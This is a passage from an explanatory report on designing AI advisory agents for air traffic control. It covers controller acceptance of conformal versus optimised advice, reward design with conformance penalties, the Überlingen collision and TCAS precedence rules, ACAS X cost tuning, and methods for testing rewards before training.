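Surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives the number as 61.) They may have distrusted automation, disliked taking advice from anyone, or changed their minds about how to solve the conflict.

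Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to find the reason. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not. That difference of two is too small to confirm the Shannon result. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, whether or not it matched their style. Some participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

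The researchers told the experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. But because the controllers accepted nearly all the advice, the test could not show whether distrust of automation leads people to reject advice.

Inconsistency among the controllers looks like a better explanation. The fourteen controllers each met the same conflict four times without advice. Seven always turned one aircraft behind the other, four always turned one in front, and three did each twice. They were much less consistent about which aircraft to turn and in which direction. Their stated preferences did not always match their actions, either. Seven controllers consistently left aircraft A passing behind B, but when a questionnaire asked for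 their preferred solution, nobody said they would take A behind B.

An agent that aims to conform should copy the controller's general plan, such as passing behind the other aircraft, and not the exact heading. A controller who turned an aircraft 15 degrees on Monday may well turn it 20 degrees on Thursday, so an agent that treats the 15 degrees as a personal preference is learning random variation.

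### MAHALO: personal, average and optimised advice

The European MAHALO project made a more direct comparison between copying controllers and optimising. The project's paper *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* gives a nickname to each combination of conformance (how closely the agent's solutions match the controller's) and transparency (how much it reveals about its reasons). An agent with neither is "Stupid AI", and one with both is "Perfect AI".

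Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the main experiment. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the analysis covers eighteen in Italy and fourteen in Sweden. Each first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they responded to three kinds of advice on two of those conflicts:

- *Personal* advice followed the individual controller's earlier solutions.
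- *Group* advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- *Optimised* advice came from a reinforcement learning system that ignored the controllers' solutions, and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

Controllers could accept or modify the advice, and in Sweden they could also reject it. Their agreement ratings were not consistently higher for the personal version.

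| Test | Which advice controllers agreed with more | Separation the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised, over personal and group | 6.6 miles |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference | 7.7 miles |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised, over group | 10.7 miles |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group, over optimised | 10.5 miles |

The changes controllers made followed a similar pattern. On conflict A in Italy, they altered the separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal. In Sweden, the averages for the same conflict were 2.02 for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice.

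The optimised advice was quite different in the two countries because the researchers had given the learning system different options. In Italy it came early and proposed a small turn that left a fairly tight gap between aircraft. In Sweden it came later and aimed for a gap of about twice the required 5 miles. "Optimal" meant the best available under one designer's choices, and the Swedish controllers had reason to find a gap of more than 10 miles excessive.

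The Italian result counts against the claim that controllers will refuse advice that differs from their own solutions. However, the personal advice may not have matched those solutions well. Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, too few to train a personal model, so the researchers worked out each controller's pattern from the recordings instead. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction or separation. Personal models can work when the data are better. Westin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which individual models of twelve novices predicted their choices better than a group model did, especially for the more consistent novices.

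Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results better support the narrower claim that controllers care how much separation the advice aims for. Controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimised target generally responded more favourably to the optimised advice than other controllers did, though many of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest letting controllers adjust a few settings, such as separation, within a system that optimises everything else. This seems a sensible compromise, because one setting is much easier for an agent to learn than a controller's whole style, and the controller can state it directly.

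### Writing conformance into the reward

A research team at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore put conformance directly into an agent's reward. Tran, Pham and colleagues, in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, showed one controller 500 conflicts on a screen. In each, the controller dragged a turning point to where one aircraft should change course before heading back to its planned exit. The agent trained on 400 of these solutions and was tested on the other 100. Its penalty had two parts:

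penalty = penalty for unsafe separation + λ × ‖N − N′‖

N is the agent's turning point, N′ is the controller's, and the lines around the difference mean the distance between them. The agent loses at least 1,000 points for an unsafe solution and about 10 for each nautical mile between its turning point and the controller's, so it should not copy a solution that brings aircraft too close together. But the formula does not penalize delay or extra distance, so if the controller habitually chooses a long detour, the agent gets its best score by choosing the same one.

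In more than 65% of the test conflicts, the agent's turning point was within about 10 miles of the controller's. This is a loose match, because points 5 miles to the left and 5 miles to the right of the route are only 10 miles apart, but a controller would not consider them the same solution. Tran and colleagues expected closer matches to win more acceptance, but did not ask the controller to judge the agent's suggestions.

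To keep efficiency in the reward, a designer can subtract a conformance penalty from the system objective:

R(a) = G(a) − βd(a)

Here d(a) is the distance between suggestion *a* and the controller's own solution, and β is the price of each mile of difference. Suppose a conflict has three safe solutions, with costs that combine delay and congestion:

| Suggestion | Cost to the system | Miles from controller's solution | Total at β = 0 | Total at β = 0.25 | Total at β = 1 |
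|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's own | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | **9** |
| Compromise | 6 | 4 | 6 | **7** | 10 |
| Best for the system | 5 | 10 | **5** | 7.5 | 15 |

With no conformance penalty, the agent recommends the best solution. At β = 0.25, it recommends the compromise, which is 1 point worse for the system than the best solution. At β = 1, it recommends what the controller would choose, which is 4 points worse than the best solution.

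There is a simple limit on this loss. If the agent prefers suggestion *a* to the best solution a*, then G(a) − βd(a) must be at least G(a*) − βd(a*). Rearranging gives

G(a*) − G(a) ≤ β[d(a*) − d(a)]

The loss in G is therefore at most β times the distance between the best solution and the controller's. The loss is small when the two solutions are close and can be large when they are far apart, which is when good advice would help most.

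That loss assumes controllers follow the advice. If they use their own solution whenever they reject a suggestion, the best suggestion saves 4 points when accepted, the compromise saves 3, and the copy saves nothing. Suppose controllers accept the best suggestion as often as the Shannon controllers accepted a colleague's solution (56.6%), and the compromise as often as they accepted their own (75%). The average savings are then nearly equal, at 0.566 × 4 = 2.26 points and 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 points. At those rates, a compromise that gives up more than about a quarter of the possible saving does worse on average than the best suggestion. Even a quarter is probably too much, because controllers would be less likely to accept a compromise than an exact replay of their own solution.

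The loss in G can also overstate the harm, for example when the controller's longer route saves radio calls that G doesn't count. The designer should ask the controller about a habit that lowers G before training an agent to imitate or overrule it. Adding the missing term to G is better than permanently penalizing the agent for differing from the controller, because the agent can then weigh radio calls in conflicts the controller has never seen.

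The agent can also avoid β by listing every solution within a set margin of the best one, then recommending whichever is closest to the controller's. With a margin of 1 point, it picks the compromise in the example. The margin directly caps the loss, and an airline or a safety regulator would find it easier to discuss than how much weight to give each mile of difference.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest, as a hypothetical guideline, that an agent start by conforming to the controller's choices and move gradually towards better solutions as trust develops. But Westin warns that a conformal system can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. Controllers who came to trust an agent because it agreed with them would have learned little about whether to trust it when it disagrees.

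### Using the controller's intention without copying it

Besides copying or ignoring the controller, another option is the *counterfactual agent* that Zhang and Bareinboim describe in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (2022). It finds out what the human intends to do and treats that intention as information about the situation, but may then recommend a different action.

This helps when the human knows something that the agent doesn't. Suppose a pilot has told the controller by radio whether the air ahead is smooth or turbulent, and the agent cannot hear the radio. Each condition occurs half the time, and the costs are:

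| Action | Smooth air | Turbulence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the route | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Small detour | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Large detour | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The controller keeps the route in smooth air but overreacts to turbulence with a large detour, for an average cost of 5. An agent working alone does better by always recommending a small detour, for an average cost of 2.5. The controller's intention is still useful, because an agent that learns it first can work out what the pilot said. This agent agrees when the controller intends to keep the route and recommends a small detour when the controller intends a large one, which lowers the average cost to 1.

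In general, the agent observes a situation s and an intended action x′, and for a single decision it chooses the action x that maximises

E[Yₓ | s, x′]

This is the average result Y of doing x when the situation is s and the human was about to do x′. An ordinary agent ignores x′. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy using x′ is never worse than the best policy without it, and that x′ adds nothing if the human's decision depends only on what the agent can observe.

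Their own example is a simulated physician who decides whether to give patients a drug. The physician knows each patient's mood and economic circumstances, which privacy rules hide from the agent. The physician's decisions led to worse results than choosing at random. Without the physician's intended decision, the agent did no better than chance, even with a complete model of how the treatment worked. When it also received that decision, it outperformed all the others.

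According to the theory, an agent should consult controllers because their intentions can reveal information it lacks, such as what a pilot has just said. This is a much better reason than politeness or winning their acceptance. An agent trained on old recordings can predict what a controller would usually do, but it makes that prediction from data it already has, so the prediction can't tell it anything new about today's traffic.

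With this method, the controller has to form a plan and enter it before seeing the advice. That is practical for a ground delay two hours ahead but may take too long for a turn needed within a minute. Zhang and Bareinboim also study agents that can get only limited human advice, which would suit a busy control room. A harder problem is that the agent relies on intentions keeping the same meaning. If controllers learn that the agent always shrinks their detours, they may enter larger ones, and it will misread the situation until it has learned the new habit. The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, so it doesn't apply while the agent is still learning.

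### Explaining the advice instead

If controllers reject unfamiliar advice because they don't understand it, an explanation might let the agent recommend the best solution without imitating anyone. MAHALO tested this by presenting the same kinds of advice in three ways. The first showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the third also added text that included the separation the agent was aiming for.

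Westin and colleagues expected fuller explanations to improve controllers' responses. They found no overall effect, and some results suggested the opposite. They think this was probably because controllers who were told the target separation could compare it with the one they preferred. When controllers in Italy received the fullest explanation of the optimised advice for conflict B, those who usually left a similar separation typically kept the advised one, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 miles.

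An explanation succeeds if it leads a controller to change unsuitable advice. Westin and colleagues therefore say that transparency should aim at understanding, even though this may lower acceptance. A designer who judges explanations by how often people accept the advice will favour persuasive ones. In the Swedish follow-up, trainees found it easier to see the reasons for a suggestion on a more detailed display, but they accepted advice equally often with and without the extra detail.

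Explaining a learning agent is harder, because the basis for its decisions is spread across the weights of a neural network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a chapter posted online in July 2026, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. They used a *saliency map*, which measures how much a slight change in each input would change the agent's estimate of its best action. The zone's coordinates mattered most when the aircraft was near the zone, and the distance to the target mattered most later.

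Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the explanations on controllers. The zone also stayed in the same place throughout the task they describe, so the network could not learn how a different position should affect its decision, and its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates may mean little. A controller who wants to know why the agent turned left instead of right would learn only that the zone was important. The researchers plan to add explanations that compare alternatives, which would be closer to what a controller needs.

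Project Bluebird has shown controllers explanations of agents' decisions, but those agents do not learn. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. The display highlighted the other aircraft that affected each decision, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes. The findings are preliminary, and the paper does not report how many controllers took part.

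The displays helped controllers find specific faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, which closes the gap by only a mile every five minutes. The controllers called this "basically nothing". They could also see that Hawk was still steering another aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation, but they could not work out why. Falcon's complete plans gave them more information but were harder to take in.

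Understanding the agents did not make the controllers trust them. One controller reported growing steadily more negative about an agent as it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still lose controllers' trust if its work falls below their professional standards. It is better for an agent to conform to those standards than to one person's habits, because controllers can discuss, teach and correct the standards.

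Designers can also build a system whose method is easier to inspect from the start. Zou and colleagues built a planner that searches for a route through a map of safe and unsafe areas, so a person can trace each step. It takes about 3 milliseconds to find a route in a Dutch sector, fast enough for controllers to try alternatives. They chose search over machine learning partly because learning systems still have problems with trust and certification. They have not yet tested whether controllers understand the planner better.

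The planner was developed from displays that don't recommend anything. In 2024 the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, introduced a display that shows controllers which manoeuvres would resolve a conflict and lets them choose. This suits controllers with different styles and works without a model of any of them. But Zou and colleagues note that such displays don't necessarily make traffic more efficient, because controllers often don't pick the best option even when they can see every safe one.

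## Why can agents and humans still clash when they share a goal?

Sound advice can be dangerous when someone else is giving conflicting advice at the same time. On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was trying to keep the aircraft apart, and both carried equipment designed for the same purpose, but the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend while the equipment signaled them to climb.

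The equipment was TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which large airliners must carry. It tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders and, if one gets dangerously close, issues a *resolution advisory* such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand, and it did not learn from experience, but the accident is still relevant to learning agents because it happened even though nothing was wrong with anyone's objective.

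### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the sequence of events from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
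| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's crew begins its descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the advice to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending.

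The controller was working alone at two workstations because his colleague was resting, and he was also handling a late Airbus on another radio frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of approaching conflicts and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger, and staff there tried eleven times to call Zurich without getting through. When the Zurich controller saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and returned to the Airbus. He did not know TCAS had issued any advice. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. He also missed the Boeing crew's radio report.

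Either the TCAS advisories or the controller's instruction would have been enough alone. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
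|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends** | The controller's plan: safe | Collision |
| **Tupolev climbs** | Also safe | The TCAS plan: safe |

Giving both advisers the same G wouldn't solve this problem, because either plan keeps the aircraft apart and so scores well. Putting more weight on safety wouldn't help either. The crews needed to know whose instruction to follow, and the controller needed to know that TCAS had issued one. With 36 seconds left, they had little time to sort out a disagreement.

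### Which instruction takes precedence?

The two crews' airlines had different rules, and each crew did roughly what its own rules favoured. The Boeing's operator based its training on FAA guidance that tells pilots to respond to a resolution advisory immediately. The Tupolev's operations manual described watching for other aircraft and following controllers' instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument.

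International rules did not settle whether pilots should follow a TCAS advisory or a conflicting instruction from the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but the warning was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". In its guide, the manufacturer told pilots to follow advisories but also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority.

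Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO has since adopted this order of precedence.

Pilots have good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller when the two conflict. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when normal separation has failed, and checking with the controller could use up the remaining time. TCAS also coordinates the advisories for the two aircraft, so a pilot who does the opposite may fly into the path the other crew has been told to take. The BFU accepts in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but argues that they have no better basis for deciding than what TCAS provides.

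These reasons do not justify ranking programs above people in general. When an agent sets miles in trail two hours ahead, there is no such urgency. By the time aircraft reach the fix, the controller has more information than the agent had when it gave the order, so the controller should take priority.

A precedence rule also works only if people know when it applies. In 2002, ICAO's procedures already barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported an advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, but the controller didn't hear the report. The BFU therefore recommended developing a way for aircraft to send advisories to controllers automatically.

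If two TCAS units choose incompatible manoeuvres at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse its advice (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). This rule works because both units apply it, even though the number is unrelated to which aircraft should climb.

TCAS might have prevented the accident by reversing its advice and telling the Boeing to climb, but its designers had restricted reversals so that frequent changes would not damage pilots' trust. At least 9 seconds had to pass after the first advisory, at least 4 seconds had to remain before the closest approach, and the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending together, and these conditions were never met. Engineers had developed a modification before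 the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it produced a reversal, which would have given enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

### ACAS X: an objective tuned to pilots and controllers

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of the TCAS rules took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, an American body that sets standards for aircraft equipment, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

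For ACAS X, engineers choose penalties and a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and a computer uses them to work out the advice. Choosing the penalties is much like choosing a learning agent's reward, although the program does not learn from its own flights.

The calculation divides an encounter into as many as 10 million *states*, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. For each state s and each possible advisory a, the computer finds the total expected cost:

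T(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × minₐ′ T(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the aircraft will be in state s′ one second later. The last term assumes that the system will give the best available advice from then on. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, when the costs are known, and works backwards one second at a time. This method, *dynamic programming*, takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. On board, the system estimates the current state every second and looks up the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

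#### Collisions and needless alerts

The collision avoidance system ACAS X gives its largest penalty for a near mid-air collision, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It gives smaller penalties for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing its direction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains that the system stays quiet unless it identifies a potential collision, to avoid distracting the pilot.

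Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an alert. An alert is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If the designers raise the penalty for an alert to 10 points, the alert has to lower that chance by more than 1 in 1,000. The ratio between the two penalties is the number of needless alerts the designers would accept to prevent one near collision.

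Needless alerts cause problems for controllers as well as pilots. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in the American data occurred during normal operations, and about half came from aircraft properly passing 500 feet apart in visual conditions. An unnecessary climb takes an aircraft away from the height the controller expects and can bring it close to a third aircraft. Avoiding needless climbs also reduces how often crews have to choose between following TCAS and following the controller.

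#### Pilots who respond late

TCAS assumes that a pilot will respond after 5 seconds. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that radar recordings show pilots behaving differently, and they use Überlingen as an example of what can happen when a system doesn't anticipate this. ACAS X instead treats the delay as random. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), it uses a *geometric distribution*, in which the pilot has the same chance p of starting to respond in each second:

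P(response starts in second k) = p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

If p is 0.2, pilots take 5 seconds to respond on average, but a third have not responded by then. About 11% have not responded after 10 seconds, and 1% after 20. A response that comes after the encounter is over makes no difference to its outcome.

Allowing for differences in how quickly pilots respond changes the best advice. If every pilot took exactly 5 seconds, an alert with 4 seconds left would be useless, and the system would not issue it, to avoid the penalty for alerting. With random delays, some pilots will respond in time, so the late alert can be worth issuing. The system also checks the aircraft's movement every second, so when a pilot doesn't react, it can choose new advice for the time that remains.

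This model fits a slow pilot better than one who has decided to obey someone else. It assumes that response times follow a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has ignored an advisory for 15 seconds is as likely to respond in the next second as one who has just heard it. The Tupolev's commander had already chosen to follow the controller's instruction, so waiting longer was unlikely to help. ACAS X can still reverse the other aircraft's advisory in such a case, so the penalty for a reversal matters a great deal.

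#### Changing the costs

Holland and colleagues tuned the penalties over fifteen months and nine versions, replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters and simulating millions of others. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter, which ruled out further reversals. The final version made about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

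The first three versions also issued fewer alerts overall than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which tell a crew to start climbing or descending. The team raised the general penalty for alerts and added one that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current and advised vertical speeds. These changes favored advice to level off, which often matches what the crew was about to do anyway. By the last version, disruptive alerts were 28% below the TCAS figure, and alerts of all kinds had fallen by at least half.

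Even with this tuning, ACAS X was safer than TCAS in the simulations. For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without either system, 36 happen with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. About 8 of those 15 are encounters that would have ended safely if ACAS X had not intervened. The drawback of gentler advice is that ACAS X has to strengthen it 6% more often than TCAS does.

These figures come from the system's developers and depend on simulated pilots, but they are good evidence that designers can fit an objective to a system's users, because the team found specific behaviour that pilots would reject and changed the costs responsible for it. Changing costs can't correct everything, though. An earlier version described by Kochenderfer and colleagues issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the model did not include that procedure. The developers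 later produced a separate version for those approaches.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* notes that no setting can remove the risk entirely, because sensors are noisy, pilots take time to respond and the alert rate has to be acceptable. The costs also don't specify whom a crew should obey, so ACAS X still needs the precedence rule.

### When people adapt to the agent

The simulations of ACAS X use a standard model of how pilots respond to alerts. If pilots get fewer false alarms, they may trust the remaining alerts more and react faster, or they may react more slowly because alerts are rare and surprise them. Either change would make the model less accurate. People also adapt to one another's changes, and the effects of this are harder to predict.

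In *Predicting Pilot Behavior in Medium Scale Scenarios*, Yildiz, Agogino and Brat propose modelling pilots' goals and letting a program work out their behaviour. They point out that Agogino's own earlier work with Tumer on traffic flow did not model pilots.

The model combines reinforcement learning with *level-k reasoning*, an idea from game theory about how far people think ahead. A level-0 pilot ignores everyone else and flies straight. A level-1 pilot assumes all the others are level-0 and chooses the best response, and a level-2 pilot assumes all the others are level-1. The program finds each best response by trial and error. Only one pilot learns at a time, so the others' behaviour stays fixed during training.

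The simulated pilots lose points for being next to another aircraft or at the same grid point as one (a loss of separation). They also lose points for straying from their assigned path and for changing heading, because people tend to avoid effort. They gain points for getting closer to their destination.

In the first test, 50 aircraft flew towards one sector on straight paths arranged so that none of them met. Yildiz and colleagues then replaced some of the straight-flying pilots with level-1 pilots, who could see eight grid points ahead and choose their own turns. Losses of separation increased at a growing rate as more of these pilots were added. Arranging the paths more tightly made the problem worse, as did limiting each pilot's view to three points.

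Yildiz and colleagues attribute this partly to paths that left no room for small deviations and to the pilots' limited view. The way the pilots learned probably contributed too. A level-1 pilot has learned to fly among aircraft that never turn, an assumption that is correct when there is only one such pilot but wrong when there are 50. One pilot turns slightly to avoid a neighbour, the neighbour does the same, and the two may then be in the way of a third.

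In another test, the team mixed the three types of pilot and varied the number of aircraft from 10 to 80. Deviations from the assigned paths grew in proportion to the number of aircraft, but losses of separation grew almost as fast as the square of that number. A small change in each pilot's behaviour can therefore matter much more in crowded airspace.

Yildiz and colleagues warn that subtle changes in behaviour after new technology arrives "may snowball into larger problems". Their simulation shows that this is plausible but does not measure it, because it compares different mixes of pilots on a simplified grid rather than following real people as they adapt over months.

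#### Rewards that hold people's behaviour fixed

The three-fix example shows how an agent's reward can become misleading as controllers gradually adapt to the agent. Suppose one agent controls all three fixes. Before it was added, controllers upstream slowed a few aircraft slightly, so that only 15 reached the sector at its busiest time. The agent prevents the worst overloads, and the upstream controllers notice that their colleagues in the next sector have stopped complaining. They reasonably put less effort into slowing traffic, and more aircraft arrive together.

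| Aircraft heading for the sector | Cost with the agent's best orders | Cost if the agent sends everything | Agent's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 125 | 80 |
| 17 | 65 | 245 | 180 |
| 20 | 140 | 500 | 360 |

With 20 aircraft, the cost is higher than it was before the agent was installed, when it was 125, yet the agent's reward has risen from 80 to 360. Maximizing the reward still leads to the best choice each day, because holding aircraft at all three fixes is the best response to 20 aircraft. But the reward is calculated relative to sending 20 aircraft into the sector, when only 15 would have come if the controllers had kept their old habits.

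In symbols, the agent's reward is

G(a, h) − G(c, h)

where a is the agent's action, c is the default and h stands for people's current habits. The designer needs to know

G(a, hₐ) − G(c, h꜀)

where hₐ and h꜀ are the habits people would develop under each policy. In the last row of the table, this is −140 − (−125) = −15, so the agent has made matters slightly worse. Retraining it on the latest traffic won't reveal this, because the new data already contain the new habits.

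A model like the one from Yildiz and colleagues could help, because its simulated people can learn again each time the designer changes the agent. The designer would then compare how the simulated people behave after adapting to each of two versions. This takes much more computation than keeping people's behaviour fixed, and if the designer guessed people's goals wrongly, the simulated people would learn the wrong habits.

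### What to design besides the objective

Everyone has to know the rule for which instruction takes precedence. A designer can teach an agent to give way by giving it an infinite penalty for contradicting an instruction that outranks its own. But the designer does not choose the pilots' or controllers' rewards, so their part of the rule has to be in their procedures and training. The rule should also cover instructions from other agents and from traffic managers.

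**Shared information** needs a communication link. The advisory never reached the Zurich controller's screen, and no penalty could have fixed that. An added agent should be able to see when a controller has overridden its order, and the controller should be able to see which of the agent's orders still apply. Once the link exists, a reward can encourage the agent to use it well, for example by penalizing a new order sent before the controller has acknowledged the last one.

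**Limits on changing instructions** are the easiest to write into a reward. Project Bluebird, for example, penalises frequent commands. The early version of ACAS X penalised changes too lightly, while the strict conditions in TCAS ruled out a reversal that could have saved 71 people. The final version of ACAS X allows one reversal, with a high penalty, and forbids a second. An agent that manages traffic flow could have a similar limit, with a person able to authorise further changes in an emergency.

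The limit should count the instructions each person receives. If five agents each change one order within ten minutes, each may stay within its own limit, but a controller who must carry out all five orders receives five changes. The agents can avoid this only if they can see one another's orders.

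## How can one test whether an added agent helps or interferes?

An agent can have a well-chosen reward and a limit on changing its orders, and still make work harder for the people around it. Designers can test for this at several stages. Checking a reward may take an hour of computing, a trial with controllers takes months, and a test in live traffic affects passengers. It makes sense to start with the quickest and safest tests and drop bad designs early.

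### Testing the reward before training

The slow way to judge a reward is to train agents on it and watch what they do. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, instead measured factoredness directly, as the share of cases in which an agent's reward and the system objective G move together. They plotted it across the states that agents might meet. A designer can estimate it by counting:

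1. Pick a state z at random, including the traffic, the weather and every agent's action.
2. Change one agent's action and nothing else, which gives z′.
3. Check whether the agent's reward and G changed in the same direction, so that [gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] is above zero.
4. Repeat many times and work out the share of cases that pass.

In the three-fix example, each agent's reward subtracts its own delay and a third of the congestion penalty. The sector's capacity is 8, 10 or 12, depending on the weather. The table gives one agent's best action under each score.

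| Capacity | Neither of the others holds | One holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Reward: send. **G: hold** | Both: send | Both: send |
| 10 | Both: hold | Reward: send. **G: hold** | Both: send |
| 8 | Both: hold | Both: hold | Reward: send. **G: hold** |

The middle column counts twice, because either of the other two fixes could be the one holding. So the reward agrees with G in 8 of 12 cases, or 67%.

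The table is more useful than the percentage because it shows that the two scores disagree only when one more hold would cut the overload from three aircraft to one. That hold reduces the congestion penalty by 40 points and adds 20 points of delay, but the agent gets credit for only 13 of the 40. Including the full congestion penalty in each agent's reward removes all the disagreements, because the reward then differs from G only by the other agents' delay, which this agent can't change.

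The percentage also depends on which states the designer samples. After training on this reward, the agents settle into a pattern where no fix holds aircraft when capacity is 12, one does when it is 10, and two do when it is 8. In those three situations, the reward agrees with G for only 3 of the 9 agents, or 33%. Training led the agents to the states where the reward is wrong, so a designer should do a short training run and repeat the count in the states the agents reach.

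With 1,000 random cases, the estimate is accurate to about 3 percentage points. At two seconds per simulation and two simulations per case, running them takes a little over an hour, and one can use the same simulated traffic to test several rewards. Agogino and Tumer tried their method on simulated rovers whose movements did not always go as planned. In the harder of their two settings, it found good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations did. It also helped them design new rewards suited to what each rover could observe.

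None of this can reveal a fault in G itself, which takes human judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare how a reward ranks whole runs with how a person ranks them. If there are no ties, their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The coefficient runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. If an instructor ranks four recordings of traffic, and ranking them by reward gives the same order except that the middle two are swapped, five of the six pairs match and the coefficient is 0.67.

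The ranking can also cover mixtures of outcomes, where a plausible reward can be badly wrong. In a driving example from the paper, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so it ranks above a parked car under this reward, although most people would rank it below.

Muslimani and colleagues had eleven reinforcement learning practitioners choose between rewards for a small test problem. Seeing the coefficient raised their success rate by 41%, and nine preferred to have it. The study was small and the task artificial, but the method would suit controllers, who can rank recordings without knowing any mathematics. It would probably have caught the Project Bluebird agent that issued 113 commands per run, if the recordings had included an aircraft weaving left and right. However, people can rank only what designers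 show them, and agents in training often find behaviour that nobody expected.

### Giving agents the trainee controllers' exam

New controllers at NATS start with a five-month course called Area Basic. It includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector, and British regulations set what the course must cover. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course for AI agents as part of Project Bluebird. In 15 workshops over a year, controllers and instructors helped them decide which of the course's practical objectives to keep.

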